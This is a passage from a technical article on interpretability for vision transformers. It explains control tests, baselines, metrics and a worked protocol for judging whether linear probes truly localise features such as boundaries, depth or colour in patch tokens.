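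Adding the direction to one region at a time would be more specific, but a successful edit would still be weak evidence about where the feature is encoded. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit at a suggested location doesn't show that the location is necessary or better than others. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this in language models by searching for the most effective edit at a given location. They found that edits at randomly chosen locations could change behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

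## Control tests for a localisation claim

Interventions show which tokens an answer depends on, but not why a probe gave those tokens high scores. The probe may have learned something other than the feature, the score may reflect the token's position, or attention may have moved the information there from other tokens. A low-scoring patch may still contain the feature in a form that the probe can't read. These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the labels, the network or the image.

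### Controls for the probe

The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels and refit the probe. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) did this for three sizes of vision transformer and 1,000 classes. Test accuracy stayed between 0.02% and 0.20%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. This result can't show that the probes don't exploit spurious correlations, though the paper cites it as support for that view. A probe that detects cows by the grass around them would also drop to chance, because shuffling breaks the link between label and grass too. A control with independently drawn labels shows little beyond the accuracy expected from guessing, because it stays at chance by construction, as *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) points out.

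A control task is more demanding because its random labels follow a rule that also holds for new data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random part-of-speech tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On tokens from the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have achieved much of its real accuracy by memorising.

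Patches have no vocabulary, but they do have positions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) built two position-based controls for language models, which also suit probes trained on patch tokens:

- Give each of the 196 cells a fixed random label. High accuracy means that the probe can identify the cell, and could therefore use location in the real task.
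- Shuffle the real labels among images, separately within each cell. This preserves how often each cell contains the feature, so the accuracy shows how far location alone can take the probe.

Neither control applies to a probe trained on the class token, whose position never varies. High accuracy on random labels is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that such accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity only if the tokens don't already contain the answer. Patch tokens with added position vectors do contain the answer, so the cell-label control mainly measures the position signal.

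To test whether any direction would produce a similar map, a researcher can replace the probe's weights with random vectors whose scores vary about as much as the probe's. If the random vectors' maps follow the object equally well, something general, such as the length of the token vectors, may be responsible. The researcher also needs a probe for another feature, such as "blue object" instead of "red object", because random vectors can't show whether the map is specific to the feature.

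The remaining control repeats the whole procedure on an untrained network. Whatever a probe finds there comes from the pixels, the position signal and the architecture. If a probe does no better on the trained network, training did not make the feature easier to read.

### Boundaries and depth in ViT-B/16

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) used two of these controls on a ViT-B/16 classifier. Linear probes, trained on patch tokens at every layer, predicted whether a patch contained an object boundary and how far away its contents were. Average precision measured how well the boundary probes ranked boundary patches above the others. Random guessing would score about 0.34, the share of test patches with a boundary.

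| Layer | Boundaries: trained | Boundaries: untrained | Depth error: trained | Depth error: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before attention) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 m | 1.20 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.88 m | 1.11 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.88 m | 1.12 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.99 m | 1.09 m |

At layer 5, the untrained network accounts for about half of the improvement over guessing (0.26 of 0.49). Without this control, the whole improvement would seem to come from training. At layer 12, the trained network is barely better than the untrained one.

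Sanghavi suggests that the untrained network's depth predictions rely on position, since the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows nearby things. A baseline that predicts each cell's average depth would test this directly.

The paper's main conclusion is that boundaries are easiest to read at layers 5–6 and depth two to three layers later, but the evidence for this order is weak. The linear probe's depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8 (0.0875 on the paper's scale), and probes with a hidden layer do best at layers 6–7 for boundaries and layer 6 for depth.

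Sanghavi also removed the component along the depth probe's direction $w$ from every token, as Venkataramanan and colleagues did for position, and applied the same probe again. The changed tokens have no component along $w$, so the probe predicts its offset $b$ for every patch of every image. The error rose by 49–165%, which the paper interprets as evidence that depth is concentrated in one direction, but the size of the increase depends on how far $b$ lies from the true depths. Removing a random direction does little because, in 768 dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to $w$, though the error still rose by 9% at layer 0 and 1.6% at layer 6, more than the "<1%" given in the text. Sanghavi acknowledges that the test shows the direction matters to the probe, not that the model uses it.

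A better check is to fit a new probe after the removal. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) did this in small sequence models, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. This can happen when a token holds the same information twice. If the token is $(y, y)$ and the original probe reads the first entry, removing that entry leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second.

Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could find the information or the process reached a set limit. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy above chance by 71% and 89% on a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Most of these removals reached the limit while some information was still readable. Removing directions also can't rule out non-linear encoding.

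### Tests for position

Each of these tests keeps the probe's target the same and changes how location relates to it.

| Test | Procedure | If content explains the map | If position explains it | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the object | Paste the same object at several places on one background | High scores move with the object | High scores stay in place | Content that has spread to nearby patches moves too |
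| Vary training locations | Show the feature equally often in every cell, then refit the probe | The map hardly changes | The pattern weakens | Some features, such as left-to-right order, depend on location by definition |
| Use blank images | Apply the probe to images with no content | The map is flat | The pattern remains | Some models produce identical tokens for a blank image |
| Subtract position averages | Subtract each cell's mean score over many images | The object stays bright | The pattern disappears | The subtraction removes real evidence where objects usually appear |

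The shifted layouts that Cui and colleagues used combine the first two tests, but only partly balance location and label.

Whether the blank-image test can reveal position effects depends on how the model encodes position. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) notes that Gemma 3 adds position vectors, so even a uniform image has different tokens at different places. Qwen2.5-VL encodes position only through rotations, which don't alter the values that attention averages. In a blank image these values are all the same, so their averages are too, and the map is flat at every layer even if position strongly affects the map of a photograph.

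Rotary models with a class token or registers can behave differently, since the values of those tokens differ from those of the patches, and some patches may attend to them more than others. Mannes and colleagues blocked attention from patches to these extra tokens. After four layers, probes for row and column were still right for 72–91% of patches at the border, but accuracy in the centre fell. The extra tokens therefore contribute to the position signal, though the border is its main source. Averaging the maps of many noise images avoids the problem of identical tokens in either kind of model.

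Position averages also provide a baseline. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes on 25 models to distinguish object patches from background in photographs with one main object. Predicting the most common label at each grid position was correct for 79.8% of patches, because photographers tend to centre their subject. The probes were correct for 95.8–98.2%.

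The paper then applied these probes, without retraining, to artificial shapes with random colours and textures, about half of which avoided the centre of the image. Accuracy ranged from 78.7% to 98.6% across models, compared with 72.1% for the position baseline. Location therefore explains little of the best models' performance, but could explain much of the weakest model's.

### Tests for spread

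For spread, researchers change what information can reach a token.

| Test | Procedure | If scores are local | If content has spread | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the object | Replace it with background and score the other patches again | Background scores stay the same | They fall | The scenery may suggest the object, and the filled area may look strange |
| Encode a crop alone | Run the model on one region without the rest of the image | The region's score stays the same | It changes | The crop changes scale and position, and removes context needed to recognise the region |
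| Block attention | Stop background tokens from attending to the object's tokens | Background scores stay the same | They fall | Information can take an indirect route |
| Compare layers | Fit a probe and draw a map at each layer | The object is bright from the start | Background patches become bright after attention | Early layers may contain the feature in an unreadable form |

If a test blocks attention from lawn tokens to dog patches, the lawn tokens may still get information about the dog from the class token, which collected it one layer earlier. The researcher should therefore block attention in both directions between the two groups of patches, and stop both groups from attending to the class token and registers. Blocking the same number of connections between unrelated patches shows how much of the change comes from disrupting the model.

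Removing patches can disrupt the model too. Covert, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models* that training with randomly dropped patches can prevent this, so patch-removal tests are more reliable on a model trained that way.

They also turned masking into a training method. A frozen copy of the model processes an image with some patches masked. The model being trained sees the whole image, but the researchers set its output tokens for the masked patches to zero, and a decoder has to reproduce the frozen copy's output from the remaining tokens. This discourages tokens from carrying content from other patches, because that content is missing from the target. The method improved patch-level object recognition for CLIP and SigLIP, but a map of the retrained model doesn't show where the original model encodes a feature.

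A bright object in an early layer's map can also make a comparison between layers misleading. In the figure-ground study, probes on early layers did reasonably well on photographs but were near chance on the artificial images, probably because they had learned colours or textures that often accompany objects.

### Tests for a missed feature

A researcher can test whether a dark patch contains the feature in another form by training a new probe on tokens from that position. The new probe should outperform the position-based control on held-out images if the transferred probe missed the feature, but not if the feature is absent.

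The figure-ground study used images divided by a curved edge and counted the convex side as the object. The best transferred probe labelled 73.0% of patches correctly, while a new probe on the same model reached 97.7%. The model encoded which side was the object, but along a different direction from the one that separates objects from background in photographs.

If a new probe trained on a patch succeeds, that doesn't show the feature came from the patch itself, because the probe can also use information that has spread there from other patches. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports an experiment in which every diagram property tested could be decoded from at least one token of the vision transformer. Such a token may contain information about the whole diagram. Failure is also inconclusive if the probe had few training images or the feature is encoded non-linearly.

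A feature can also appear to be missing because the researcher started from the wrong source token. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* tested this by training separate classifiers on four summaries of the same frozen SigLIP tokens:

- the model's own summary token;
- the mean of all patch tokens;
- a weighted mean, with weights learned from the labels alone, which the paper calls a foveated readout;
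- the mean of the tokens in the marked target region.

In the main task, the classifier had to name the colour and shape of one small target, such as a red circle, among 10 to 50 other objects, some of which shared its colour and others its shape. The paper paired each image with one in which the target's label had changed, and counted a pair as correct only if the classifier got both images right. A second task used pairs of questions about photographs, such as one about the colour of the upper animal and one about the colour of the lower animal.

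| Summary | Small target | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 2.8% | 1% |
| Question without the image | – | 2.3% |
| Summary token | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Mean of all patches | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Learned weights | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Target region | 99.3% | 33.0% |

All four summaries were at least 99.6% accurate when the target appeared alone, so clutter caused the failure. If changing the target affects $M$ of $N$ tokens, the mean of all tokens moves by $M/N$ times the average change in those $M$ tokens. Here the target covers at most four of 729 tokens, so the mean moves by at most about 0.5% of that average change, while every other object adds its own variation.

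A failed probe on a summary token is therefore poor evidence that the patches lack a feature. The target-region summary succeeded, which shows that the target's tokens contain the answer, but not that other tokens lack it. Averaging an equally small region elsewhere would test whether other tokens contain it too. These classifiers also had a hidden layer and were trained separately for each summary, so their results don't show that a linear probe trained on one token would work on others.

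### Tracing contributions back to patches

Another way to find where evidence came from is to follow the model's own sums. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, split the last attention update of CLIP's class token into one contribution per patch:

$$C_i = W_{\text{proj}} \sum_h A^h_{0i}\, W^h_{OV}\, \mathrm{LN}(x_i)$$

$A^h_{0i}$ is the class token's attention weight on patch $i$ in head $h$. $W^h_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ maps the result to the space where CLIP compares images with texts. The group compared several vectors at each patch with the text for an object in COCO photographs. For CLIP-B/16, the table shows how often the highest-scoring patch lay inside the object's box, and the mean score inside the box minus the mean score outside it.

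| Vector at each patch | Highest patch inside | Inside minus outside |
|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 19.9% | −0.042 |
| Last layer's value vector | 21.8% | 0.000 |
| Last layer's attention output | 48.9% | 0.091 |
| The same output plus the old token | 19.2% | −0.043 |
| Contribution to the class token | 65.7% | 0.275 |

The map from the final patch tokens is inverted, but the map from the same patches' contributions to the class token is aligned. This fits the theoretical argument that information can change direction on its way to the class token. The contributions also include the class token's attention weights, and value vectors without those weights did much worse.

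A contribution identifies which token supplied the content in the last layer, but not which pixels that content came from, because $x_i$ has already been through all the earlier layers. It also omits what the class token collected in those layers. A patch with a low contribution may still contain the feature if the class token attended to it only weakly.

*SAP-ViT* addresses the step from tokens back to pixels. Its classifier averages the final patch tokens $e_i$ with learned weights $\alpha_i$, so the score for class $c$ is an exact sum:

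$$\ell_c = b_c + \sum_i \alpha_i\, W_c \cdot e_i$$

For the tokens with the largest weights, another network estimates a context vector, meant to represent what the token contains beyond its own patch. The method then highlights input patches that resemble this vector. However, part of the training pushes the vector towards the token's own input patch, so a highlighted patch may just look like that patch and not have supplied any information to the token. The paper calls the result approximate and not causal.

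One paper tested its localisation maps by adding or removing the highest-ranked patches and recording the model's prediction. The insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.333 for brain scans, better than the next-best method's 0.183. For pneumonia X-rays it was 0.130, below the 0.248 of LIME, an older masking-based method. These tests show whether the model's prediction depends on the highlighted pixels. To learn which pixels affect one token, researchers still need to mask the input and score that token again.

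### Measuring agreement with an outline

Three measures are common:

- Intersection over union is the number of patches that are both marked and on the object, divided by the number that are either. It requires a threshold.
- Ranking accuracy is the AUC for single patches, the chance that a random object patch scores higher than a random background patch.
- Pointing accuracy is the share of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies on the object.

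Suppose the three object patches in an image score 4, 2 and 1, and the five background patches score 3, 0, 0, −1 and −2. A threshold of 1.5 marks two object patches and one background patch, so the intersection of the marked patches and the object patches is 2 and their union is 4. The object patch scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of one object patch and one background patch.

| | Intersection over union | Ranking accuracy | Highest patch on object |
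|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.50 | 0.87 | Yes |
| All scores lowered by 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Background score of 3 raised to 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | No |

Lowering all the scores by the same amount affects only the measure with a threshold, so that measure is a poor choice when the probe's offset doesn't suit patch tokens. A single high-scoring background patch affects pointing accuracy more than it affects the other measures. Whichever measure researchers use, they should also apply it to the position baseline.

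Confidence intervals should treat images, not patches, as independent. Patches in one photograph share its object, lighting and scenery, and attention mixes their tokens. If each image has $m$ patches, and the errors on two patches from the same image have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean error is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent patches. For 50 images of 196 patches and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 20.5. The 9,800 patches give about as much precision as 480 independent ones, and an interval calculated as if all the patches were independent is about 4.5 times too narrow.

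A simple way to estimate the uncertainty is to calculate the measure for each image, draw images at random with replacement many times, average the measure over each draw, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of those averages. If several images share a pasted object or a background, the researcher should draw them as a group.

### A protocol for "red object"

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "red object" on the class token at a middle layer of a vision transformer that feeds a vision-language model. Half the images contain a red object, and the others contain the same kinds of objects in other colours. Red walls and floors are equally common in both halves, and objects appear equally often in every part of the image. The numbers below are invented.

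1. Test the probe on held-out images. It is 93% accurate, compared with 64% on an untrained network and 50% with shuffled labels. The researcher can claim that training made "red object" easier to decode from the class token, but nothing yet about patches.

2. Draw maps for 200 new images with outlined objects. Ranking accuracy is 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.81–0.87. The position baseline reaches 0.52, random directions at most 0.63, and a "blue object" probe 0.66. The claim is now that patches showing red objects tend to score higher than the background, and that this is partly specific to red.

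3. Move a red mug from left to right on the same background. The mean score at the left location falls from 2.0 to 0.4, and the score at the right location rises from 0.3 to 1.9. Scores on noise images differ by at most 0.2 between cells. This supports the claim that the mug's presence, and not a fixed position pattern, causes most of the difference.

4. Replace the mug with background. The mean score of the other patches falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so their tokens contain some information that depends on the mug. Then restore the mug and block all exchange between its tokens and the others. Its own score falls only from 2.0 to 1.5. The researcher can now claim that the mug's tokens encode "red object" mainly from the mug's own patches. If the score had fallen to 0.2, the claim would have to be that the encoding depends on the surroundings.

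5. Investigate the failures. Shiny red objects are often dark in the map, but a new probe trained on their tokens is 88% accurate on held-out images, compared with 53% when the labels are shuffled within each cell. These tokens therefore encode the feature in a form that the original probe misses. If the new probe had also failed, the claim would be only that a linear probe with this much training data could not find it.

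6. Ask the vision-language model for the mug's colour and make an interchange intervention, replacing the mug's tokens with those from an image that differs only in having a blue mug. The answer changes to "blue" in 81% of pairs, compared with 3% when the researcher replaces equally many background tokens. The claim is that the model's answer depends on colour-related information in the mug's tokens at this layer. It doesn't follow that the model reads this information along the probe's direction.
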